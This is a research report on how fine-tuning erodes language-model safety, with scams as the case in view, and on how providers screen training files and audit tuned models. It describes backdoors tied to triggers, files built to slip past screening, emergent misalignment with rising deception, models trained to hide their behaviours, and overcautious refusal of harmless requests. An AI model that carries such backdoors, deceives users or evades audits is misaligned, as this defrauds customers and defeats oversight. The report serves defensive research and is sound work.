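One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues. An answer that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, but safety training has done little to stop an answer that opens by agreeing from going on to help. Fine-tuning then only has to shift the first few predictions. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions could do this by accident, because nearly all the answers in such datasets start by helping.

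Developers can make safety training affect more than the opening words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the probability of the tokens in unsafe answers at each position. In three models, training in stages had roughly three times the total effect of a standard method, and the gain persisted well past the opening words. The resulting models better resisted attacks that get past the opening of an answer, but this does not show whether they would also resist fine-tuning.

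A second explanation concerns the model's internal state. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change across that list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusals in each chat model studied depended on one direction. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

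Describing refusal as a single direction now looks too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks beyond a model's abilities, and found distinct directions that share a common core. If many refusals depend on one small core, a small change to the weights could disturb them all at once, which would help explain why training on one topic weakens refusals on others.

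Qi and colleagues suggested that harmless training might make a model forget its safety training. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. They trained the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in an original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The probes still separated the two almost perfectly at the last token of the request in all 138 versions, including the one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

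The change appeared at the last token before the answer. The probes kept a median of 38% of their original separation there where refusals had weakened, compared with 87% where refusals had held. The tuned models had therefore kept the information that a request was harmful, but it was less distinct at that token. That fits the idea that refusals depend on an answer's first words.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change they found causes the weaker refusals. The probes also worked less well on requests from sources they were not trained on.

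In mixture-of-experts models, Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning also changes which experts handle harmful requests, so these requests may bypass the experts that refusals depend on. In three models, larger changes in this routing were associated with more unsafe answers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several more proposed causes, including a tendency for models to revert towards what they learned in the much larger pretraining stage. These explanations can all be partly right, because they describe the same change in the model's words, internal state and weights.

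### When narrow training spreads

In the experiments described so far, someone still had to make a harmful request. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad content can also make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions on other subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

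Fine-tuning on risky financial advice, which is closer to investment scam material, can have the same effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on such advice, then asked it 168 questions on other topics, eight times each. A judge rated 34.5% of the answers as both misaligned and coherent. The share was 26.8% for a version trained on harmful medical advice and 27.3% for one trained on dangerous sports advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial data raised the misaligned share from 0% to 40.7% in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

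Haseeb and Tahir also looked for a common cause. In all three versions of their model, the same three small components were among the five that contributed most to the misalignment. When they restored each version's top five components to their original behavior, the finance version's share of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% on a separate set of questions. The exact sizes are uncertain because that set had only nine questions.

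The effect is real but far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o with insecure code, then tried 12 open models. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it consistently. This seems to conflict with Haseeb and Tahir's result, which came from a model with only 3 billion weights. The training material is a likely reason for the difference, because bad advice to people resembles other harmful answers more closely than flawed code does. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between the effect and model size.

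Ordinary data can reduce the misalignment caused by harmful fine-tuning. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models trained on an even mix of bad advice and normal chat. Only one, a Qwen model given risky financial advice, became noticeably misaligned, in 18% of its answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a model already trained on insecure code.

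In the same work, training on many kinds of artificial bad advice caused broad misalignment, but training on data written by people did so only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Most of the chat logs that a scam group would have on hand are at least partly written by people, so training on them might produce a model that helps with scams but otherwise behaves normally.

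Schreiber and Goldstein found that their models usually learned most of the narrow task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, an earlier version of the model had at least 90% of the skill and no significant misalignment. A defender who finds no odd behavior on unrelated topics therefore can't conclude that the training was harmless.

Newer models may be more resistant. Domingues and colleagues measured how far training pushed each model towards eight kinds of bad behavior, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, while the two most recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.079 and 0.001. Qwen's score may be low because their fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not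 measure the variation between repeat runs, which Cao and colleagues found to be large.

### Fraud and deception

Few researchers report results for fraud separately, and those who do measure one of two things. Some test whether a model will help a user deceive someone else, as a scammer would want. Others test whether the model itself becomes dishonest, which matters more to the customers of an honest company that uses it.

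Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety more in some categories than in others. Fraud and deception was among the four most affected, along with malware, economic harm and political campaigning, in both models and with every harmless dataset they examined. They suggest that developers may have included fewer examples of these categories in safety training, or that the imbalance comes from pretraining. Each category had only 30 requests, so one answer shifts its rate by more than three percentage points, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the pattern was repeated across models and datasets.

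Fine-tuning weakens safety training unevenly, even among fraud-related requests. Cao and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, after training on Alpaca, answered a request about tools for collecting email addresses, which are useful for phishing, but still refused one about stealing personal information for fraud. These are single examples, so they illustrate the unevenness but don't measure it.

Narrow training has had some of its clearest effects on honesty. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, the largest increase across their six tests. Misalignment on their own broad test rose by 13.4 points. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data caused wider misalignment and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

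Domingues and colleagues found that deception increased in all eight of their models, though in Qwen3.8-27B the change was almost nil. Their scale divides each rise by the room left for the behavior to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers that show the behavior. Gemma-4-31B had a low average score but scored 0.425 for deception. If a model had been deceptive in 50% of answers before training, that score would mean about 71% afterwards. Such rises look large on this scale because the original models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of their answers to these questions.

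A short general test can miss deception. Many researchers still use eight open-ended questions from the original experiment on insecure code. In the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on misaligned answers to mathematics problems scored zero on those questions, but their deception had risen by 0.31 on the scale above. A provider worried about scams needs to measure deception separately as well as bad behavior overall.

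### From test questions to a working scam

Removing a model's refusals gives access to whatever ability it already has, but the training can reduce that ability, so a model that no longer refuses is not necessarily a skilled scammer. Kim and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning lowered scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 85.4 to 77.5 for gpt-oss-20b and from 78.9 to 66.5 for a large Mixtral model, while Qwen3-30B-A3B lost only half a point. In Qi and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating for general conversation fell from 8.00 to 7.46 out of 10 after training on 100 harmful examples. Attackers can therefore often keep most of a model's ability, but these tests do not cover persuasion.

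*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the difference between a safeguarded model and the same model with its safeguards removed often widens as models grow. A harmful-answer rate that is a minor concern in a weak model can therefore be a serious one in a strong model.

The test questions also differ from the requests made in real scam work. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a common set of single, direct questions about fraud, divided into identity theft, phishing, false advertising, scamming and counterfeiting. The workers in the Cambodian compounds mostly asked for translations and friendlier replies, and rarely needed to mention a crime.

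The wording of test requests can by itself greatly change the result. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) added an explicit statement of criminal purpose to each harmful request, and the share that a small Qwen model answered harmfully fell from 22.94% to 5%. Scammers have no reason to state their purpose, and the models that Çetin and colleagues tested already complied with nearly all disguised phishing requests. Fine-tuning has almost no refusals left to remove for tasks like those, so tests built from blunt requests are likely to exaggerate how much a scammer gains from it.

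The gain could be greater for tasks that leading models still refuse, such as running an entire romance scam without human help. The refusal studies described here can't settle this because they score single answers to single requests. Cao and colleagues also used only English training data, whereas the Date Bait network wrote to its victims in Indonesian. A better test for scams would give the original and the tuned model the same long conversation, in the language the scammers use, and measure how far each one gets.

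## Checking customers and training data before a fine-tuning job

Customers who buy fine-tuning from a provider need an account and must upload their training examples, so before training starts the provider can turn the customer away, reject the file or choose a safer way to train the model. These steps do not affect someone who retrains a downloaded model on their own hardware.

### Who may fine-tune

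OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, the company also barred those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which is set for January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions.

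OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, saying that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). These reasons are technical and commercial, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI had found widespread abuse. The closure still keeps out any scam group that had not already fine-tuned a model there.

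Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and is keeping fine-tuning open for longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the company's blog, davevoutila (2026) told existing customers that they could keep tuning these two models until at least the end of September 2026. New customers had to start by March 31. Tuned versions of both models can run until March 31, 2027, and tuned versions of GPT-4.1 can run for a year after Microsoft stops offering training on it. A model tuned on Azure can therefore remain in use longer than the same model tuned at OpenAI.

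Sawers adds that Google still offers managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and that Amazon still offers it for Anthropic's Claude. Google Cloud lets customers train Gemini on example answers or on preferences between answers. Google has been slower to make its newest models available for tuning. In a forum post titled *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked what to do when that model shut down in June 2026, because no Gemini 3 model could yet replace it.

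The published requirements for these services are mostly about permissions. According to Microsoft's *Troubleshooting for Azure OpenAI fine-tuning*, even a senior administrator needs a specific role to start a job on Azure. The *Model Fine-Tuning Guide* for gemini-ex, a third-party programming library, lists a Google Cloud project with billing enabled and a suitable user role as requirements. On AWS, customers need to create a role that lets Amazon's service read the training files, as described in *Model customization access and security*.

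Such rules stop unauthorized employees from starting a job or reading company data, but they do not establish whether the company itself is honest, because a scam company with a payment card can give its own staff the required roles.

Newer services have made fine-tuning easier. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Thinking Machines Lab opened its tuning service, Tinker, to the public in December. Customers write a short program as if for a single processor, and Tinker handles running it across many graphics cards, a task that used to take highly specialized skills. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* require customers to follow an acceptable use policy and give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor their activity and uploads, which would include training files.

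A provider could also ask new customers what the model is for and confirm that the business exists. These checks would not stop a criminal who controls a real company's account, but they would make the training file easier to judge, because the provider could compare its payment details with the company's own.

### How a classifier scores a file

Most screening of training files relies on a classifier, a model trained on labeled examples to recognise certain kinds of harmful text. The classifier reads one example from the file at a time and scores it for each category of harm, often between 0 and 1. The screening program flags any example with a score above a set threshold.

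To choose a threshold, the provider runs the classifier on examples whose correct labels it already knows and measures the detection rate and false positive rate at several thresholds. Suppose a fraud classifier with a threshold of 0.5 catches 75% of fraudulent dialogues and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might cut the false positive rate to 0.1%, but also cut the detection rate to 40%. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed fraud does compared with wrongly rejecting a customer.

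The provider also has to decide how many flagged examples make a file unacceptable. Rejecting a file for a single flag would be unfair to honest customers with large files. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that an honest file gets at least one flag is

$$P(\text{at least one flag}) = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

where $f$ is the false positive rate and $n$ is the number of examples. Even at a rate of 0.1%, an honest file of 1,000 examples has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A provider therefore has to tolerate some flags or have a person read the flagged examples. If it simply tolerates them, a few fraudulent examples can pass along with the false alarms.

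A small training file can be as dangerous as a large one. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples, and Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with just ten.

### What happens to a flagged file

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the procedure on Azure. Before training, a program checks the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above set severity thresholds, which customers cannot change, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. The customer is not charged and may correct the file and try again. After training, Microsoft tests the tuned model against the same categories.

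Microsoft says it does not store training data as part of these evaluations and keeps only the final decision on whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects customers' privacy but leaves investigators with less evidence if the model is later used in a scam.

According to OpenAI's rejection message, which a customer copied into a forum post titled *Fine-tuning blocked*, the file either "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is meant to produce outputs that violate them. The words "too many" suggest that OpenAI tolerates some flagged examples.

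Neither company's published categories include fraud. OpenAI lists 13 categories for the test it runs on a model after training. The closest to fraud is "illicit", which covers advice or instructions on committing illicit acts. A scammer's message to a victim contains no such instructions, just a request for payment like those in honest invoices.

OpenAI may screen training files for more kinds of violation than its public moderation tool covers. The customer who posted the rejection message had already run the file through that tool, set to flag anything scoring above 0.001, and it flagged nothing. OpenAI had also accepted the same file for the older GPT-3.5. The rejection may instead have been a mistake. The customer insisted that the file was clean, but nobody else on the forum could check.

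Honest customers can also have good reasons to upload harmful text. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked Microsoft for help after it rejected a file with 70 examples flagged for violence. Her organization needed those examples to build a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed the organization to adjust the filters on finished models, but the screening of training data still blocked the job.

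A bank training a model to recognise scams would run into the same problem if providers added a fraud category, because its file would be mostly scam messages. Providers would need a way to approve such customers in advance, with a person confirming that the file labels the messages as scams.

### How accurate the screening is

Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, compared several filters on five sets of harmful prompts, each combined with the same harmless ones. They scored the filters with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful:

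$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

OpenAI's moderation tool scored between 44.4% and 81.0% across the five test sets. Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, ranged from 9.3% to 89.7%. The researchers' own filter was steadier, at 79.8% to 93.4%. It compares a model's internal numbers for each prompt with the typical difference in those numbers between harmful and harmless prompts. None of the sets focused on scams, and scores varied so widely that a provider can learn little about a filter's performance on one kind of harmful text from a good score on another.

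The filter's false positive rate also depended on the customer's material. It wrongly flagged about 0.1% of prompts made from news articles and 2.3% of school mathematics problems, but 23% of everyday instructions. Customer-service conversations are probably more like everyday instructions, so the filter could remove a large part of a shop's legitimate training data.

The filter also judges only the request in each example, not the answer. This works when a customer uploads openly harmful questions with helpful answers, but it can miss a fraudulent customer-service dialogue, where the victim asks the question and the agent's reply is the harmful part.

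*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, showed through tests on OpenAI's service that attackers can get past checks that examine training examples one at a time. A provider therefore has to examine the dataset as a whole, for instance by having AI agents inspect it or by measuring its effect on the model's internal activity, and then test the tuned model. Screening single examples is still worth doing because it takes little effort and stops careless offenders.

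### Mixing refusals into the training

A provider can also make fine-tuning less damaging, usually by adding safety examples to the customer's file. These are mostly harmful requests paired with refusals, and they train the model to refuse such requests while it learns the customer's task.

Ham and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with files of 1,000 examples, made up of school mathematics problems and varying shares of harmful material. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 test requests after training. The last column is the average score on mathematics, the task the customer wanted the model to learn.

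| Method | No harmful examples | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% | 39.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 1.0% | 6.4% | 30.9% | 53.7% | 41.9% |
| Harmful examples filtered out | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 41.3% |
| Filter, safety examples and a "teacher" model | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 47.0% |

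Mixing in safety examples helped most when there was little harmful material. When half the file was harmful, the model still gave harmful answers more than half the time. Filtering did much better, but Ham and colleagues had trained the filter on a separate part of the same public collection that supplied the harmful examples. A provider facing a real scammer would not have that advantage.

When Ham and colleagues replaced the mathematics problems with everyday instructions and made 10% of the file harmful, the tuned model gave harmful answers more often with the filter (46.5%) than without it (23.7%). It is not clear why. Adding safety examples to the filtered file lowered the rate to 4.9%, which is a reason to use both the filter and safety examples.

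Providers normally finish a model's safety training before tuning it on the customer's file. In the method in the table's last row, Ham and colleagues instead start from a model without safety training and teach it the customer's task and refusals at the same time. A separate teacher model, which already refuses harmful requests, removes harmful prompts from the customer's file. It also supplies its probabilities for each word of a refusal, which give the new model more to learn from than the text alone.

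Using the teacher and the filter reduces the conflict between training on the customer's data and training for safety. When Ham and colleagues trained a model on both kinds of data without a teacher, the two produced opposing adjustments to the model in more than 35% of comparisons. With the teacher and the filter, the figure was about 30% or lower. However, the provider has to train a teacher and add as many safety examples as the customer uploads, which roughly doubles the data for each job.

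### Choosing the safety examples

Adding safety examples can also backfire. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open-weight models on seven harmless tasks, including translation, coding and medical exam questions. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, using one of two public collections, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

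| Model | Task data only | Random examples from BeaverTails | Selected examples from BeaverTails | Random examples from Aegis | Selected examples from Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails to the task data made all three models more harmful than fine-tuning on the task data alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor-quality examples in the collection. A provider that adds safety data without testing the result could therefore make its models less safe.

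Their selection method picks examples of refusals that a model has not yet learned. The model first answers each harmful request in the collection. A program then uses the model's internal numbers to compare each answer with the collection's refusal, and ranks the requests by how far the answer falls short. The highest-ranked examples go into the training file, since requests the model already refuses add little.

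Selection improved on random choice in every case, but Mistral, the least safe of the three models before tuning, still gave harmful answers at least 30% of the time. These customers were also harmless, so the experiment does not show that 1% of safety data would counteract a file designed to do damage.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, usually improved performance on the customer's task but weakened safety further. Honest customers therefore have a reason to raise it. A provider could cap the learning rate, but some customers would then get a less capable model.

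### The cost in unnecessary refusals

In the DataRx experiments, adding safety examples generally changed task accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. The greater drawback is that models begin to refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues found that these refusals generally rose as harmful answers fell.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how often a model refuses harmless requests after developers train it intensively on refusals. A model with 8 billion weights, trained only on difficult harmful requests, refused 32–36% of plain harmless ones. When the training also included an equal number of harmless requests written to look suspicious, that share fell to 14–17%, but the success rate of one set of attacks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version of the model and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another.

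This was general safety training, so a shop should expect a smaller effect when a few refusals are added to its fine-tuning job. But a support assistant that turned away even one customer in seven would be useless, and the shop would probably move to a provider with looser checks.

### A file with eight fraudulent dialogues

Suppose a furniture shop uploads 1,000 customer-service dialogues. In eight of them, the agent politely asks the customer to pay an extra fee into an account that does not belong to the shop. The owner may be planning a fraud, or may not know that a dishonest employee handled those conversations.

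| Check | What it would notice | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's access rules | A shop that has never used the service, which OpenAI would turn away | Anything in an established customer's file |
| Microsoft's four harm categories | Threats, abuse or sexual content in any dialogue | All eight payment requests |
| A filter that reads only the customer's side | Harmful requests from customers | All eight, because the fraud is in the agent's replies |
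| The fraud classifier described earlier, with a threshold of 0.5 | About six of the eight, along with about 20 honest dialogues | The other two, and who owns the account |
| Safety examples mixed into training | Nothing in the file, though the tuned model should keep more of its refusals | All eight, which remain in the training data |

The fraud classifier would flag about 26 dialogues, or 2.6% of the file. A provider that rejected only files with more than 5% flagged would accept this one. Roughly one in four of the flagged dialogues would be fraudulent, but an employee reading them could not tell which without knowing the shop's real account number. Deleting all 26 would leave two fraudulent dialogues in the file.

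Mixing refusals into the training data does little here because they teach the model to decline harmful requests. A customer who asks why a sofa is late is making a harmless request, so the model has no reason to refuse, and its answer could still include the false fee.

A program that listed every account number and payment link in the file would have a better chance of catching the eight dialogues. It might show that they use an account that appears nowhere else in the file, which a classifier reading one dialogue at a time can't detect. Shops do change banks, so the provider would still have to ask the owner to explain the account. Asking would also alert an honest owner who didn't know about it.

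Even if the file passes, the provider doesn't know what the model will learn from it. Eight examples in 1,000 may be too few to have any effect, or the model may ask for the fee only when a customer complains about a late delivery. To find out, the provider has to test the tuned model with those complaints.

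## Testing a fine-tuned model before it is released

After training, a provider can test the tuned model and withhold it from the customer if it fails. By then the provider has the training file, the original model and the tuned model, so it can check whether a suspicious example in the file changed what the model writes.

### The tests that providers run now

OpenAI tests a fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and sets a pass threshold for each. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and names the category, so that the customer can adjust the data and retrain. Microsoft simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model. If too many answers fall into any of its four harm categories, Microsoft refuses to deploy the model and doesn't charge for the training.

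Honest customers' models sometimes fail these tests. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a small version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned to plan data analyses, had failed OpenAI's test. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and the new model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this and suggested retrying in a day or two. The fault was probably in the test, but the customer could show this only because they had an earlier job to repeat.

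Neither company describes adapting its test to the file that a particular customer uploaded.

### An AI agent that investigates the whole job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built a check that does use the customer's file. They gave each fine-tuning job to an AI agent, a language model that decides for itself which tools to use and when. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with written instructions but no extra training. It could take these steps in any order and repeat them:

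1. Read examples from the training file, one at a time. A second model can also go through the whole file in blocks of 100 examples and pick out suspicious ones.
2. Send the same question to the original model and the tuned model, and compare the answers.
3. Run a benchmark (a standard test), made up of the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, and get the share of harmful answers.
4. Run the benchmark again in a form adapted to the training file, for instance with a system prompt that appears there. The agent can write short programs to help with this.
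5. Report the evidence and give the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

A score of 0 to 2 means the tuned model behaved appropriately throughout, and a score of 9 or 10 means it failed severely and systematically. The provider sets a threshold and flags any fine-tuning job whose score reaches it.

To test the agent, Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to make 13 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were malicious and reproduced attacks that other researchers had published. The other five were benign and were trained on general instructions, a collection of helpful answers, facts about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones.

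The malicious files were hard to catch by screening. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of them. In one file, where 1% of the examples were malicious, the tool flagged some harmless examples but none of the malicious ones.

None of the eight malicious models was built for scams, although the benchmark includes requests about fraud. In one audit, the agent asked both the original model and the fine-tuned one for a phishing email, using a system prompt from the training file. The original model refused, and the fine-tuned one wrote the email.

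### Behavior that a standard test misses

A backdoor makes a model behave harmfully mainly when a condition is present, such as a particular system prompt or a signal in the request. An attacker can create one by including harmful examples in the training file only alongside that condition. Standard tests omit the condition, so the model mostly refuses harmful requests as it did before fine-tuning.

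A provider can't guess which condition triggers a model's harmful behavior, because almost any text could be the trigger. But the trigger usually has to be in the training file for the model to learn it, so an agent that has read the file can add the trigger to the test.

The reports that Egler and colleagues published from individual audits show how much difference this makes.

| Tuned model | Harmful answers in the standard test | Harmful answers with the condition added |
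|---|---|---|
| Malicious, tied to a system prompt | 10% | 84% |
| Malicious, tied to a different system prompt | 0.67% | 31.33% |
| Malicious, tied to a signal in the request | 6.33% | 40.33% |
| Malicious, with 1% malicious examples | 2.33% | 51% |
| Benign, general instructions | 7.33% | No condition to add |
| Benign, proteins and disease | 7.33% | No condition to add |
| Benign, helpful answers | 2.33% | No condition to add |

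A provider that ran only the standard test and blocked every model above 5% would have released two of these four malicious models and blocked two of the three benign ones. Each figure comes from a single audit, so the exact values would vary if the agent repeated it.

When the agent gave the original model the system prompt from the file with 1% malicious examples, only 5.33% of its answers were harmful, compared with 51% for the tuned version. Most of the difference therefore came from the training rather than the prompt.

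In a scam model, the condition might be an ordinary subject that no standard list of harmful requests includes, such as a complaint about a late delivery.

### Detection rates and the choice of threshold

The table shows the share of malicious audits that the agent flagged at three false positive rates.

| Tools given to the agent | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
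| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, questions and summaries of the file | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| File, questions, adapted benchmark and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
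| All of these, plus writing programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

None of the agent's tools did well alone. With the full set, the agent flagged the model in 90 of the 160 audits of maliciously fine-tuned models (56.2%), at a 1% false positive rate. It caught every kind of attack at least some of the time. It did worst on a model trained on number sequences produced by a misaligned model, because nothing in the training data looked harmful.

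The full set of tools is the best choice if a provider accepts 1% false positives, but three of the smaller sets do better if it accepts none. This is because the agent flagged one of the 100 audits of benign models when it had all the tools and a threshold of 9. To avoid that false positive, the provider would have to raise the threshold above 9, and only 10 of the 160 audits of malicious models scored that high. When the agent had only the file, the questions and the adapted benchmark, it gave fewer extreme scores to benign models, so the provider could use a threshold that still caught 45.3% of malicious ones. Extra tools help the agent prove that a malicious model is dangerous, but they also give it more chances to find a fault in a benign one.

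The bottom two rows differ only in whether the tool set includes writing programs, yet their detection rates at 1% false positives are 52 percentage points apart. Writing programs is useful for some attacks, but it can't plausibly explain that gap, since the two sets perform almost equally at 5% false positives. A few benign models with high scores are a more likely cause. A provider should therefore test many more benign jobs before using the first two columns to choose its tools.

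The 1% false alarm rate is also uncertain. It comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five benign models, each audited 20 times. Repeated audits of the same model show how consistent the agent is, but reveal little about how it would treat the variety of files that real customers upload. Even if the audits had covered 100 different customers, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult benign cases, so the rate for ordinary customers could be lower.

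### Why most alerts would be wrong

Malicious jobs are probably rare, and that has a large effect on how far a provider can trust an alert. The share of alerts that are right is

$$\text{share right} = \frac{m\,d}{m\,d + (1-m)\,f}$$

where $m$ is the share of jobs that are malicious, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false positive rate.

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 20 are malicious. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the agent flags about 11 of the malicious jobs. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,980 benign jobs. About one in ten of the flagged jobs is therefore malicious.

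The figure of 20 malicious jobs is an assumption, since providers do not publish how many they receive. About half of the alerts would be right if there were 200 malicious jobs, or if there were still 20 but the false positive rate were cut to 0.1%. If the true false positive rate were 5.4%, only about one alert in 50 would be right.

If one alert in ten is correct, a flagged job is about 50 times more likely to be malicious than a job that hasn't been audited, which has a 1 in 500 chance. That is a good reason to look more closely at the customer, but not to ban them.

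### Repeating the audit

Auditing the same job several times can reduce false alarms. A single agent can give too much weight to a few odd examples, and its scores vary between attempts. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits of a job and gave the reports to another agent, which could read the full records, investigate further and set the final score. When the auditing agents could only inspect the training file and query both models, this method detected 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

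Auditing a fine-tuned model is fairly cheap. A simple audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a final one would probably cost at least $11, about a tenth of the price of the job.

A provider could spend less by auditing every job once and repeating the audit only for those it flags. In the example above, the first round would cost about $10,000 and the second about $1,200. The second round could clear many of the 100 benign jobs flagged in the first, but it would not catch the nine malicious jobs the first had missed. Lowering the first-round threshold to allow a 5% false positive rate would catch about 12 of the 20 malicious jobs, but it would also send about 500 benign jobs to the second round. Egler and colleagues did not test a two-stage check, so its accuracy is unknown.

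Detection also depends on which model runs the agent. When the agent had the training file and could question both models, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. The open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B gave benign models suitably low scores but could not get the malicious ones to show their harmful behavior. Egler and colleagues did not use Anthropic's Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material. A provider that wants to audit with its strongest model may therefore have to relax that model's safeguards for this purpose.

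Newer models would probably do better than these, which date from 2024 and 2025. Attackers can also adapt. Egler and colleagues expect some to design files to confuse or mislead the agent, although the researchers' own attempts to distract it failed.

### Searching for an unknown behavior

When the training file doesn't reveal a harmful behavior, an auditor has to find it by talking to the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent can do this. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

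The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful addition was a second model that wrote many varied opening passages for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Letting the agent write its own passages did not help, so the gain came from the number and variety of the tests.

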